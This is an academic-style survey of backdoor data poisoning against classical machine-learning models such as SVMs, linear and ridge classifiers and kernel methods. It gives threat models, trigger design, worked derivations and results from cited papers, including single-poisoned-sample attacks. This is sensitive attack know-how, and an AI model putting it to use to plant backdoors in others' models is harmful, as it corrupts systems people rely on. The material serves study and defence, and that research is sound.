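# Backdoor poisoning of classical machine-learning models: support vector machines, linear models, trees and nearest neighbours

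## Backdoor poisoning and the models it is tested on

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a small number of training examples so that the trained machine-learning model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a certain mark, but otherwise behaves normally. Research on the attack grew rapidly from 2017, starting with neural networks that recognise images, and most of the literature still concerns them. Support vector machines, linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are older and simpler, but they also learn from data that outsiders can sometimes access. Less is known about whether and how the attack works on them.

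Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter. An attacker puts a small mark, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, in ordinary spam messages, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the filter's training data. The filter learns to associate the mark with the "not spam" label. The attacker can then get most spam through by adding the same mark, and the user has no reason to suspect anything because the filter handles unmarked mail as well as before.

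The mark is the trigger, and any message that carries it, in training or later, is a triggered sample. The target class is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "not spam". As an invented example, suppose the attacker planted 200 of the 10,000 messages in the training set, so the poisoning rate is 2%. If the filter correctly sorts 970 of 1,000 unmarked messages, its clean accuracy is 97%. If the attacker adds the mark to 500 new spam messages and 480 reach the inbox, the attack success rate is 96%. The attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high.

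Conventions differ a little. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tables of data, divides the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones, which hardly matters at 2% but turns a rate of 20% into 25%. For attack success, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the trained model, T the function that applies the trigger, t the target class and y the true label of x. The condition y ≠ t keeps legitimate mail out of the count, since it would have reached the inbox anyway. Even so, a filter that lets 5% of spam through before anyone tampers with it will show a success rate of about 5% with no backdoor at all, so the figure needs a baseline. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added another check. They attacked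 face-recognition networks with a pair of glasses as the trigger, and also measured how often the wrong glasses worked. Ideally that number is zero.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Researchers were poisoning classical models well before 2017, but mostly to make them less accurate overall. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov copied a training point from one class, flipped its label, and then moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the support vector machine's loss on a separate validation set, recomputing the trained machine after each step. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, using a linear support vector machine and 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. One starting image, a 7, came to look more like a 1 during the attack.

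This attack has no trigger. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later account of it, assumes that the attacker leaves the test data unchanged, and the damage affects all of that data. This makes the attack fairly easy to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes in its catalogue of attacks that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal such poisoning.

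Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two aims. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on 8,000 images from MNIST, and separately on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by about 7 percentage points. To plant the backdoor, they stamped a white 3×3 square in the corner of the chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. At the same 20% rate, this lowered logistic regression's accuracy by a quarter of a point, and the model put 98.8% of triggered test images in class 0. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

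The basic attack therefore works on classical models, but the test conditions favored the attacker. The square is plainly visible, and the lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%. Khan and Abusaqer also give no success rate for the unpoisoned models to compare with.

An evasion attack uses adversarial examples at test time against a model whose training was not tampered with. The attacker looks for a small change that moves an input across the decision boundary, usually a new change for each input. Some perturbations are universal, so the same one fools the model on most images and looks much like a backdoor trigger. But an evasion attacker has to find an existing weakness, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and uses the training process to create the weakness. NIST lists backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data.

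### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model lets the attacker insert or modify some training examples, set their labels, and later add the trigger to inputs. The attacker cannot change the training code or the model's parameters. How much the attacker knows varies from paper to paper. Chen and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the model or the training set, and still got above 90% attack success by adding 57 images with sunglasses to a dataset of around 600,000 faces. To prove theorems about the worst case, Manoj and Blum assume the attacker knows the distribution of the data and the true labelling rule. They also require that the trigger leave the true label unchanged, as when an invisible pixel is added to a spam email. This requirement rules out painting a 0 over a 7 and counting the digit classifier's new answer as a successful attack.

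Control of the labels is the most doubtful of these powers, and Biggio and colleagues identified it as a practical limit in 2012. Their example was again a spam filter, one that takes its labels from its users. An attacker can send any message but can't make the recipients file it as "not spam". The attacker in the opening example must therefore have some access to the labels or be able to fool the people who assign them.

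Clean-label poisoning doesn't need that access. The attacker plants triggered samples whose labels are correct, such as legitimate newsletters containing the mark. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls the ordinary mislabelled kind "dirty-label". Clean-label poisoning works badly in its plain form. When Turner and colleagues applied triggers only to images that already belonged to the target class, attack success on their image networks passed 50% for just one class, even at 25% poisoning. Their explanation is that the model can already classify those images from their normal content, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They got the attack to work by first distorting the images slightly to make them harder to recognise.

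The extra effort was worthwhile because mislabelled samples are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images by how badly each one fitted its label. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images in the set were among the 300 worst.

### Patches and added vectors

An attacker can apply a trigger by overwriting part of the input or by adding something to it. Chen and colleagues used overwriting for the glasses: wherever the glasses are opaque, the pixel takes the glasses' value, and elsewhere the face shows through. The white square in the corner of a digit works in the same way. An added trigger has the form

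T(x) = x + η

with the same vector η for every input x. This is the version that Manoj and Blum analyse for linear classifiers. Turner and colleagues used something close to it to make their trigger fainter, raising or lowering the existing pixels by a fixed amount and then clipping them to the valid range.

The difference matters for theory because an added trigger moves every input by the same distance in the same direction, while a patch moves each input by an amount that depends on the pixels it covers. The two are nearly the same on MNIST, where the corners are almost always black, but not on photographs. Chen and colleagues also tried blending, which replaces an image x with αk + (1 − α)x, where k is a pattern and α is a ratio between 0 and 1. This adds a faint pattern and dims the whole original image.

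### Linear classifiers and their losses

A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

from the features x, a vector of weights w and an offset b, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Write the classes as y = +1 ("not spam") and y = −1 ("spam"). Training then means choosing w and b to minimise

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²

The loss L measures how badly the score fits the label of training example i. The second term penalises large weights, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much this penalty counts. According to scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* guide, the three common linear models differ in their loss: hinge loss gives the linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic loss gives logistic regression, and squared error gives ridge regression. A ridge classifier treats the labels −1 and +1 as numbers to fit, according to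 scikit-learn's *Linear Models* page.

The losses treat planted examples quite differently. The two right-hand columns below show values calculated for a triggered message labelled "not spam". In the first column, the message is really spam and the clean model scores it at −2. In the second, it is legitimate mail and the clean model scores it at +2.

| Model | Loss L(y, f) | Mislabelled, score −2 | Correctly labelled, score +2 |
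|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | max(0, 1 − yf) | 3 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + exp(−yf)) | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Ridge classifier | (y − f)² | 9 | 1 |

In all three models, the mislabelled message has a large loss, which the optimiser can reduce by giving weight to the trigger. The correctly labelled message has almost no effect on the weights. With hinge loss it has none, so an SVM trained with that message is identical to one trained without it. Ridge regression even penalises scores above +1, so training on the message pulls its score down. Turner and colleagues explained why plain clean-label poisoning fails for neural networks, and for these models the same explanation follows directly from the formulas.

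### Support vector machines and kernels

SVM software usually puts the adjustable constant on the loss instead of the penalty. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* guide, the primal problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b))

over w and b. A large C means weak regularisation. Dividing the earlier objective by 2λ gives this one with C = 1/(2λ), although the exact factor depends on how a given program writes its objective, which is worth checking before comparing numbers between papers. The function φ maps the input to a longer list of features, so that a flat boundary in the new space can be a curved one in the old. For a linear SVM, φ(x) is just x.

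Nobody has to compute φ. The same problem has a dual form, with one coefficient αᵢ for each training example: minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ = 0

Here K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) is the kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. The dual and the finished classifier need only these similarities. The most common nonlinear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

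K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ sets how fast. For two points at distance 1, the similarity is 0.90 when γ = 0.1 and about 0.00005 when γ = 10, so with a large γ each training example influences only its close surroundings. (Biggio and colleagues write γ/2 where most software has γ.)

Once training has fixed the coefficients, the SVM scores a new input by

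f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

Most terms are usually zero, because training examples well on the correct side of the boundary get αᵢ = 0. The others are the support vectors. Those exactly on the margin, where yf = 1, generally have a coefficient between 0 and C, and those inside the margin or on the wrong side have αᵢ = C. An SVM's score is a weighted vote among stored training examples, and C caps the weight of each one, including any that an attacker planted.

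### Why study these models

Companies and hospitals hold much of their data in tables, for which tree ensembles and linear models are standard tools. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites strong backdoors against XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted decision trees, one of them clean-label. In malware detection, NIST reports, researchers have carried out clean-label attacks on SVMs, random forests and gradient boosting. Classical models can also be trained on features from neural networks. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) passed photographs through AlexNet, a pretrained image network, with its weights frozen, and trained SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers on the resulting features. An attacker in that setting still puts the trigger in the photograph, but the classifier receives only the features that the network computes from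 it.

The other reason is that the training problems for SVMs, logistic regression and ridge are convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and one can often calculate how a planted example changes the solution. The 2012 attack on SVMs depended on this. Biggio and colleagues could write down the derivative because the coefficients shift smoothly as the poisoned point moves, as long as no training example enters or leaves the set of support vectors or reaches the cap C.

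## How a linear classifier stores a trigger

The only place a linear classifier can keep a trigger is its weights. If the attacker adds the same vector η to every input, a triggered input gets the score

f(x + η) = w·(x + η) + b = f(x) + w·η

The shift w·η is the same for every input. A spam message has a negative score, and the trigger gets it into the inbox exactly when the shift is larger than the message's margin, which is the distance from its score to zero. Suppose five spam messages score −0.4, −0.9, −1.3, −2.1 and −3.0. A shift of 1.5 gets the first three through, for an attack success rate of 60%, and a shift of 3.1 gets all five through.

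The success rate therefore depends on how much weight the model has along η and on how confidently it classifies ordinary spam. The attacker can also make the trigger stronger or weaker at test time than in the training data. Doubling η doubles the shift, so if w·η is positive, a strong enough trigger will flip any message.

### One trigger cannot swap two classes

The shift that pushes spam towards "not spam" also pushes legitimate mail further into "not spam". Since w·η has to be positive to let spam through and negative to get legitimate mail blocked, one added trigger can't do both, even for a single correctly classified message of each kind.

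Because of this limit, Cinà and colleagues had to use a separate trigger for each class. Their attack relabels each class as the next one, which with two classes means swapping them. The limit also applies with more classes. A linear classifier for the ten digits computes a score for each digit and picks the highest, and an added trigger changes the score for digit k by a fixed amount sₖ. Turning 0s into 1s requires s₁ > s₀, turning 1s into 2s requires s₂ > s₁, and so on, until turning 9s into 0s requires s₀ > s₉. These ten conditions cannot all hold. Sending every digit to the same class causes no such conflict.

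A patch that overwrites pixels complicates this. If the patch puts the value pⱼ on each covered pixel j, the score changes by

Σⱼ wⱼ(pⱼ − xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the covered pixels. This is nearly constant in the black corners of MNIST digits, but on a photograph the patch also removes whatever evidence the covered pixels gave about the true class. In principle, one patch could then swap an image of class A with an image of class B, but only if the remaining pixels ranked the two images the wrong way round. If the linear classifier sits on top of a network such as AlexNet, the shift also varies from photograph to photograph, since the network responds differently to the same patch in different surroundings.

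### The trigger in the weights

The dual form of the SVM gives w = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢxᵢ, a weighted sum of training examples. If a pixel is 0 in every clean example, its weight in the clean model is therefore 0, and changing the pixel at test time does not affect the classifier's score. The pixel can get a nonzero weight only from poisoned examples in which it is nonzero.

Cinà and colleagues showed this by plotting the weights of linear SVMs as images. They trained on 7s and 1s from MNIST and poisoned 10% of the training data with a 3×3 trigger in the lower right corner. The poisoned model had larger weights overall, with high values in that corner. For airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they plotted how strongly the score responds to each pixel and again found high values at the trigger's position. The weight vector also grew longer as they gave the poisoned samples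 more influence in training, so these linear models learned the backdoor by increasing their weights.

For least-squares regression there is a formula for the weight that the trigger receives. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, first fit the model to the poisoned data without the trigger, then add the trigger as one more feature z. In the simplest case z is 1 for triggered examples and 0 for the rest. Its weight is

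z·e / z·(I − P)z

where e holds the errors (label minus prediction) of the model without the trigger, and P projects onto the other features. The numerator adds up the errors on the triggered examples. The denominator measures how much of the trigger's pattern the other features can't already predict. If they can't predict it at all, the weight is just the average error on the triggered examples. In a worked example, spam that scores −2 but has the label +1 has an error of 3, so the trigger gets a weight of 3, exactly enough to bring the spam's score up to +1. If the other features partly predict the trigger, their own weights shift to compensate.

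The formula agrees closely with real training. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, used a 4-pixel square in the corner of MNIST digits as the trigger and poisoned 10% of the data, with class 0 as the target. The paper compared the predicted change in the weights with the change after full retraining. The difference looked like faint noise, and both changes aligned with the trigger.

Granziol and Flynn also ran the attack on softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes. They put a 2×2 cross on 10% of the images that weren't 0s and relabelled them as 0. Accuracy on clean images was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% without poisoning. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the test images that both the clean and the poisoned model classified correctly. On the other 20.2%, another digit still scored higher than 0 after the shift. Khan and Abusaqer reached 98.8% with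 logistic regression, but they used a larger square and twice the poisoning rate.

### A worked example in an unused direction

The simplest case to calculate is a direction u, of length 1, along which the clean data do not vary and are always 0. Suppose the attacker plants m identical points, each equal to ru and labelled +1, in the training data of a linear SVM with no offset b. Each point is a bare trigger of length r, with no message attached. The clean data have no influence on the weight v along u, so training chooses v to minimise

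½v² + mC max(0, 1 − rv)

While rv is below 1, the slope of this function is v − mCr, so it pays to raise v as far as mCr. Once rv reaches 1 the hinge loss is zero, and any further increase only adds to the penalty. The learned weight is therefore

v = min(mCr, 1/r)

It rises with r, peaks at r = 1/√(mC), and then falls. The table gives its values for four poisoned points with C = 1, along with the shift rv that the same trigger causes at test time and the corresponding values for squared loss.

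| Trigger length r | Weight, hinge loss | Shift, hinge loss | Weight, squared loss | Shift, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

With a short trigger, all four points have the maximum coefficient C and the SVM still can't fit them properly. A small weight is enough to bring their score to 1 when the trigger is long, so the SVM doesn't increase it further. If an attacker trains with a trigger of length 4 and then uses one of length 1, the shift is only 0.25. Training with a trigger of length 0.5 would have made that shift 2.

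The squared-loss columns follow from a theorem that Granziol proves for m identical poisoned points in kernel ridge regression. It assumes that these points dominate the change in the model at the trigger, and in an unused direction they are the only thing that changes it. For a linear model the shift is then

mr² / (nλ + mr²)

where n is the number of training examples (the table uses nλ = 1). This approaches 1 but never reaches it, since squared loss and its penalty always settle on a compromise.

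With either loss, bare triggers can't produce a shift above 1 unless the attacker uses a longer trigger at test time. A shift of 1 flips only the spam that scores between −1 and 0. Mislabelled spam produces a larger shift. If a planted message scores −2 without its trigger, training with hinge loss increases the trigger's effect until it adds 3 to the score, provided that the regularisation allows this much weight and the other weights don't change.

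### One poisoned point from an attacker who knows everything

In the worked example, one point is enough to plant some weight. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that one point can make any chosen weights optimal if the attacker knows all the other training data. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. For a convex loss, a model is optimal when the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. The attacker therefore chooses target weights a, adds up the honest examples' gradients at a, and plants one point whose gradient g cancels the total.

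For linear regression, such a point always exists. Its features are x = g and its label is y = a·g − 1. The model with weights a predicts a·g, which is 1 more than the label, so the point's gradient is 1 times x, which is g. This works for any weights a the attacker chooses, including the clean weights plus a large weight on a trigger.

Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but the lemma behind it fails there for some targets. For example, in a model with one feature and a target weight of 1, no point labelled 0 or 1 has a gradient of −1 at that weight, because the lowest possible value is about −0.28. A point that the model classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient, which limits how strongly one example can keep the model at the target weights.

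The attack on linear regression also has a practical weakness, because the planted point has to match the sum of the gradients of thousands of honest examples, which can be a very long vector. Hoang notes that limiting feature values, as with pixels between 0 and 255, prevents one point from manipulating the model arbitrarily.

Another defence is to cap the length of each example's gradient, or to replace the average gradient with a geometric median. Hoang proves that this fails in high dimensions if there are enough poisoned examples. With H honest and P poisoned examples, an attacker can keep a model with at least 169H²/P² weights stuck at any target they choose. The theorem assumes that honest features spread equally in all directions and that H is much larger than the number of weights. With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million weights. With only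 one poisoned example, the assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### One poisoned point from an attacker who knows less

Real attackers rarely see the whole training set. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor in a linear model with one poisoned sample. VC theory, a standard way to estimate how many examples learning needs, gives much larger numbers.

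In the revised version the attacker has to know five things: the training method, the number n of training examples, the constant C, a bound R on the length of every clean example, and a bound B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker picks a random direction and plants a single point xₚ of length r along it, labelled +1. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given example. Let τ be a number that, with high probability, exceeds the absolute cosine of the angle between xₚ and every clean example. The theorem for the linear SVM then requires

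r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

and at test time the attacker adds B·xₚ to an input.

The proof is by contradiction. If the trained model gave xₚ a score below 1, the point would still have a positive hinge loss, which would pull the weights towards xₚ with a strength of Cr². The penalty on large weights would oppose this pull with a strength of less than 1, and the clean examples together would add at most CnτRr, because each is nearly perpendicular to xₚ. If r satisfies the bound, the pull is stronger than both combined, so the model can't be the optimum. The trained model must therefore give xₚ a score of at least 1. Adding B·xₚ then raises any input's score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so every triggered input scores zero or above, which counts as the target class.

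The bound is very conservative because it covers the case where all n clean examples push against the poisoned one at once. For a dataset of 2,000 emails with 57 features each, a 99% guarantee requires τ of about 0.56, so r must exceed 1,100 times R. In the 2025 version, the attacker chose a direction and needed to know the mean and variance of the training data's total length along it.

If the attacker knows an unused direction, the clean examples can't push back at all. Setting τ = 0 reduces the bound to

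r > 1/√C

This matches the worked example with m = 1, where 1/√C is the shortest length at which the SVM fits the poisoned point completely. Ridge regression needs a longer point because its score never quite reaches the label. With C = 1 and a label of 1, the formula in the 2025 version gives a length of about 4.4 for a score within 5% of the label.

A backdoor in an unused direction also leaves every clean prediction unchanged. Peinemann and colleagues prove this by splitting w into a part along xₚ and a part perpendicular to it. Clean inputs have no component along xₚ, so their losses depend only on the perpendicular part, while the loss on the poisoned point depends only on the part along xₚ. The squared length of w is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts, so training solves two separate problems, and the perpendicular part is the same as in a clean model. Clean inputs therefore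 keep the same scores, and measuring clean accuracy can't reveal the attack. The proof only covers models without an offset b, because both problems would share the offset and the poisoned point could move it slightly.

To check this, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature that was 0 in every clean example and used it for the attack. On 100 random test samples, the clean and poisoned models gave predictions that matched to two decimal places. Their guarantee is weaker in other directions. It guarantees only that the error on clean data is at most slightly higher than the error on the poisoned distribution, which helps only if the trained model is close to the best possible predictor.

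### Experiments with a single point

For the linear experiments, Peinemann and colleagues used scikit-learn's LinearSVC for two classification datasets and Ridge for two regression datasets, all with C = 1. Spambase has about 2,000 training emails, each described by 57 numbers such as word frequencies, and Phishing has about 5,000 websites with 30 integer features each. The Parkinsons models predict the severity of patients' movement symptoms from voice recordings, and the Abalone models predict the age of shellfish from their measurements. In the revised version of the paper, which averages results over ten random splits of the data, one poisoned sample was enough to make the classifiers give the attacker's label to every patched test example.

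The 2025 version gives exact figures, from five splits and with the poisoned point placed along the direction in which the data vary least:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Patched inputs given the attacker's label, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 82.89% | 81.81% | 18.33% | 100% |
| Phishing | 92.47% | 92.37% | 0.02% | 100% |

The 18.33% for Spambase has a standard deviation of 36.65 points, which is what one split at about 92% and four at zero would give. So in one split, the patch probably worked on most emails before any poisoning. A clean model can have some weight in the direction of least variation, and a long enough patch will exploit it. On Parkinsons, the mean squared error on clean data rose only from 0.165 to 0.166.

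Regression is harder to attack than classification. A patch only has to push a classifier's score across zero, so one that is stronger than necessary still works. With a regression model, the attacker wants a particular output and must know the model's prediction for each input to choose the patch's length. When Peinemann and colleagues removed the attacker's access to the trained model, the attack became less accurate, although a longer poisoned sample partly made up for this.

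The poisoned points were much shorter in practice than the theorem requires. On Spambase and Parkinsons, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean example, but the test-time patch stayed within that length only on Spambase. In the theorem, the patch is B times as long as the poisoned sample, so a model with scores up to 5 needs a patch five times as long. The longer patch shifts the score by more than the 1 that a bare trigger provides, but it can also push the triggered input far outside the range of normal data.

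Moving an input in a random direction changes every feature by a fractional amount, some up and some down. Phishing's features are integers and word frequencies can't be negative, so an attacker who can only send emails or build websites couldn't create most of the resulting vectors. An attacker who can write directly to the training table would find this easier, but would still have to get the patch into the inputs at test time.

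Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether anyone would notice the poisoned sample, and left evading detection methods to future work. Even a short sample can be conspicuous. If it lies along an unused direction, it has a non-zero value where every clean example has zero, so a simple check of each direction's range would find it at any length.

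## How a kernel support vector machine absorbs triggered samples

A linear classifier stores a trigger in its pixel weights. An SVM with an RBF kernel instead scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored training examples, plus an offset b₀. A planted example with a nonzero coefficient stays in the model and changes the score of any input that resembles it.

### From planted example to support vector

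Suppose an attacker copies a spam message x from the training set, adds the trigger t and labels the copy "not spam" (+1). The original stays in the training set with its label of −1.

The planted message almost always becomes a support vector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls an example with a coefficient of 0 a "reserve point", and deleting one leaves the model unchanged. So if the planted message were a reserve point, an SVM trained without it would already score it at +1 or higher, but a filter that still recognises the message as spam scores it lower.

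As the planted message's coefficient rises from 0, each unit adds 1 to the message's own "not spam" score, because an input's RBF similarity to itself is 1. Other inputs gain less the further they are from the planted message. The original spam message is close by, so its score rises too. If it was on the margin at −1, it is now inside the margin, and its own coefficient has to rise to bring it back. That lowers the planted message's score, so both coefficients keep growing until the planted message's score reaches +1 or its coefficient reaches C.

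If an attacker plants many similar messages, some may have no effect, because once a few have raised the score in their neighbourhood above 1, the others there become reserve points.

Cinà and colleagues plotted this process for an RBF SVM with γ = 10 on a two-dimensional toy dataset, gradually raising the weight of the planted samples in the training loss. With λ = 10, the SVM fitted these samples only when they counted as much as the clean ones. With λ = 1, a much lower weight was enough. Their curves for real images follow the same pattern.

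### How similar triggered and clean inputs are

The conflict between the planted message and its original depends on how similar the kernel makes them. Assume that t is orthogonal to every difference between clean inputs, as it is when the trigger lights up pixels that are black in every clean image. Adding t to two inputs does not change the distance between them, so

K(x + t, x′ + t) = K(x, x′)

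If only one of them carries the trigger, Pythagoras gives a squared distance of ‖x − x′‖² + ‖t‖². The exponential turns this sum into a product:

K(x + t, x′) = b K(x, x′), where b = exp(−γ‖t‖²)

Two triggered inputs are therefore as similar as their originals, while a triggered and a clean input are less similar, with the original similarity multiplied by b. Setting x′ = x shows that b is also the similarity between an input and its triggered copy. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) also combines an RBF kernel with an added trigger, in a proof about image networks.

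The value of b depends only on γ‖t‖², the product of γ and the trigger's squared length. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 square in a black corner has a squared length of 9, so γ = 0.005 gives b = 0.96. A 6×6 square has four times the squared length and gives b = 0.84. Quadrupling γ instead would lower b by the same amount but also make the clean images less similar to each other.

These identities also give the score of a triggered input before any poisoning:

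f(x + t) = b f(x) + (1 − b) b₀

On a clean RBF model, the trigger pulls every score towards the offset. With b = 0.5 and an offset of zero, a spam message's score moves from −2 to −1, so the message is still classified as spam. But if the offset is positive and the trigger is long enough, the clean filter lets nearly all triggered spam through. A linear model doesn't have this problem when the trigger lies in an unused direction, so comparing against an unpoisoned baseline matters more for an RBF SVM.

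If the clean data vary along t, the similarity between x + t and x′ is also multiplied by exp(−2γ t·(x − x′)). A trigger that points from spam towards legitimate mail therefore makes triggered spam more similar to legitimate mail. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) varied the angle between the trigger and the direction from one class to the other in its kernel smoothing simulations.

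A patch that overwrites pixels also removes any differences in the area it covers, so two patched images are at least as similar as their originals. Chung, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation*, tested white squares of different sizes on CIFAR-10, after compressing the poisoned training set into 100 synthetic images. Their kernel came from a three-layer neural network. Enlarging the square from 2×2 to 32×32 pixels raised attack success from 65.7% to 100%, while clean accuracy stayed between 41% and 42%. The largest square covers the whole picture, so every input triggered with it is the same white image.

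### A worked example in kernel ridge regression

The SVM's coefficients usually have no simple formula. Kernel ridge regression, which also serves as a model of very wide neural networks, scores inputs with the same kind of kernel sum but uses squared loss, so its coefficients come from a set of linear equations. As a worked example, take n clean copies of one message x labelled −1 and m triggered copies labelled +1, with m smaller than n and no offset. Training minimises

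n(f(x) + 1)² + m(f(x + t) − 1)² + λ‖f‖²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in the kernel's feature space. At the minimum, the total coefficient of each group equals its total error divided by λ. Solving the two resulting equations gives

f(x + t) = [1 − b² − λ(b/m − 1/n)] / D

f(x) = −[1 − b² + λ(1/m − b/n)] / D

with D = (1 + λ/n)(1 + λ/m) − b², which is always positive. The model has learned the backdoor when f(x + t) is above zero, which happens exactly when

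λ(b/m − 1/n) < 1 − b²

The clean message always stays on the correct side because 1/m is larger than b/n. The table shows results for nine clean copies and one triggered copy.

| Similarity b | Backdoor learned if λ is below | Triggered score, λ = 0.1 | Triggered score, λ = 1 | Squared norm ‖f‖² as λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.37 | −0.42 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4 |
| 0.1 | no limit | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.2 |

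With b = 0.9, the clean message and its triggered copy are nearly identical but have opposite labels. The model can still fit both, but only with large coefficients that almost cancel. As λ goes to 0, the clean message's total coefficient approaches −10 and the triggered copy's approaches +10. The score is then −10 + 9 = −1 at the clean message and −9 + 10 = +1 at the triggered copy. Even moderate regularisation rules out coefficients this large.

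With b = 0.1, the triggered copy is nearly isolated from the clean copies, and no amount of regularisation stops the backdoor. Under very strong regularisation, the triggered score is proportional to m − bn. The planted copy adds 1 and the nine clean copies subtract only 0.9, so the score stays positive. The backdoor works at any λ whenever b is at most m/n.

Planting more copies of the poison also raises the limit on λ, from 0.24 with one copy to about 1 with three at b = 0.9. Multiplying both n and m by ten raises the limit tenfold, so at a fixed λ and a fixed poisoning rate, a larger dataset makes the backdoor easier to learn. Granziol, like Chung and colleagues, multiplies λ by the number of training examples, which cancels this effect. In their convention, the limits in the table would be a tenth as large.

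Chung and colleagues define conflict loss as the average squared error on the poisoned training set after training. In the worked example with λ = 1, it is 0.25 for b = 0.9 and 0.04 for b = 0.1. One of their attacks searches for a trigger pattern that lowers this loss.

In the example, the squared norm of the weight vector approaches 2/(1 − b) as λ goes to 0. No dataset allows a smaller squared norm if a message is to score −1 and its triggered copy +1, with or without an offset. The difference between the two scores is the inner product of the weight vector with φ(x + t) − φ(x), a vector whose squared length is 2 − 2b. For the scores to differ by 2, the squared norm of the weight vector must be at least 4/(2 − 2b), which is 2/(1 − b).

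### What hinge loss changes

In an SVM, the cap C limits the total coefficient of the m planted copies to mC. In the same worked example, scoring the clean message at −1 and the triggered one at +1 requires a total coefficient of 1/(1 − b) on each side, so C must be at least 1/(m(1 − b)). With one planted copy, the minimum C is 10 when b = 0.9 and 2 when b = 0.5.

The attacker only needs a score above zero, and this takes less. If the planted copies are all at the cap and the clean message is on the margin, the triggered score is

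f(x + t) = mC(1 − b²) − b

With one planted copy, the backdoor works when C is above 4.7 for b = 0.9, or above 0.67 for b = 0.5. As with ridge regression, it works at any C if b is below m/n.

This calculation leaves out the offset, as does the SVM analysed by Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Most software includes an offset, which requires the coefficients of the two classes to have equal totals. The single planted copy then succeeds only if C is above 1/(2(1 − b)), which is 0.56 even for b = 0.1. If C is lower, the offset puts both messages in the larger class, spam.

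Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, proved general versions of both limits. If the classes are unequal in size and C is small enough, an SVM assigns every training point to the larger class. If a boundary can separate the classes and C is above 2/G², where G is the gap between them, the cap no longer affects the solution. Their results also hold for kernels, with distances measured in the feature space. In that space, a message and its triggered copy are √(2 − 2b) apart, so for one planted copy the second threshold is 1/(1 − b), the same value as in the worked example.

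The example contains no legitimate mail. In a real dataset, clean examples of the target class also influence the offset, so it doesn't depend on the planted samples alone. But every mislabelled triggered copy is still close to its clean original, and the gap between the classes can't be wider than the distance between the two.

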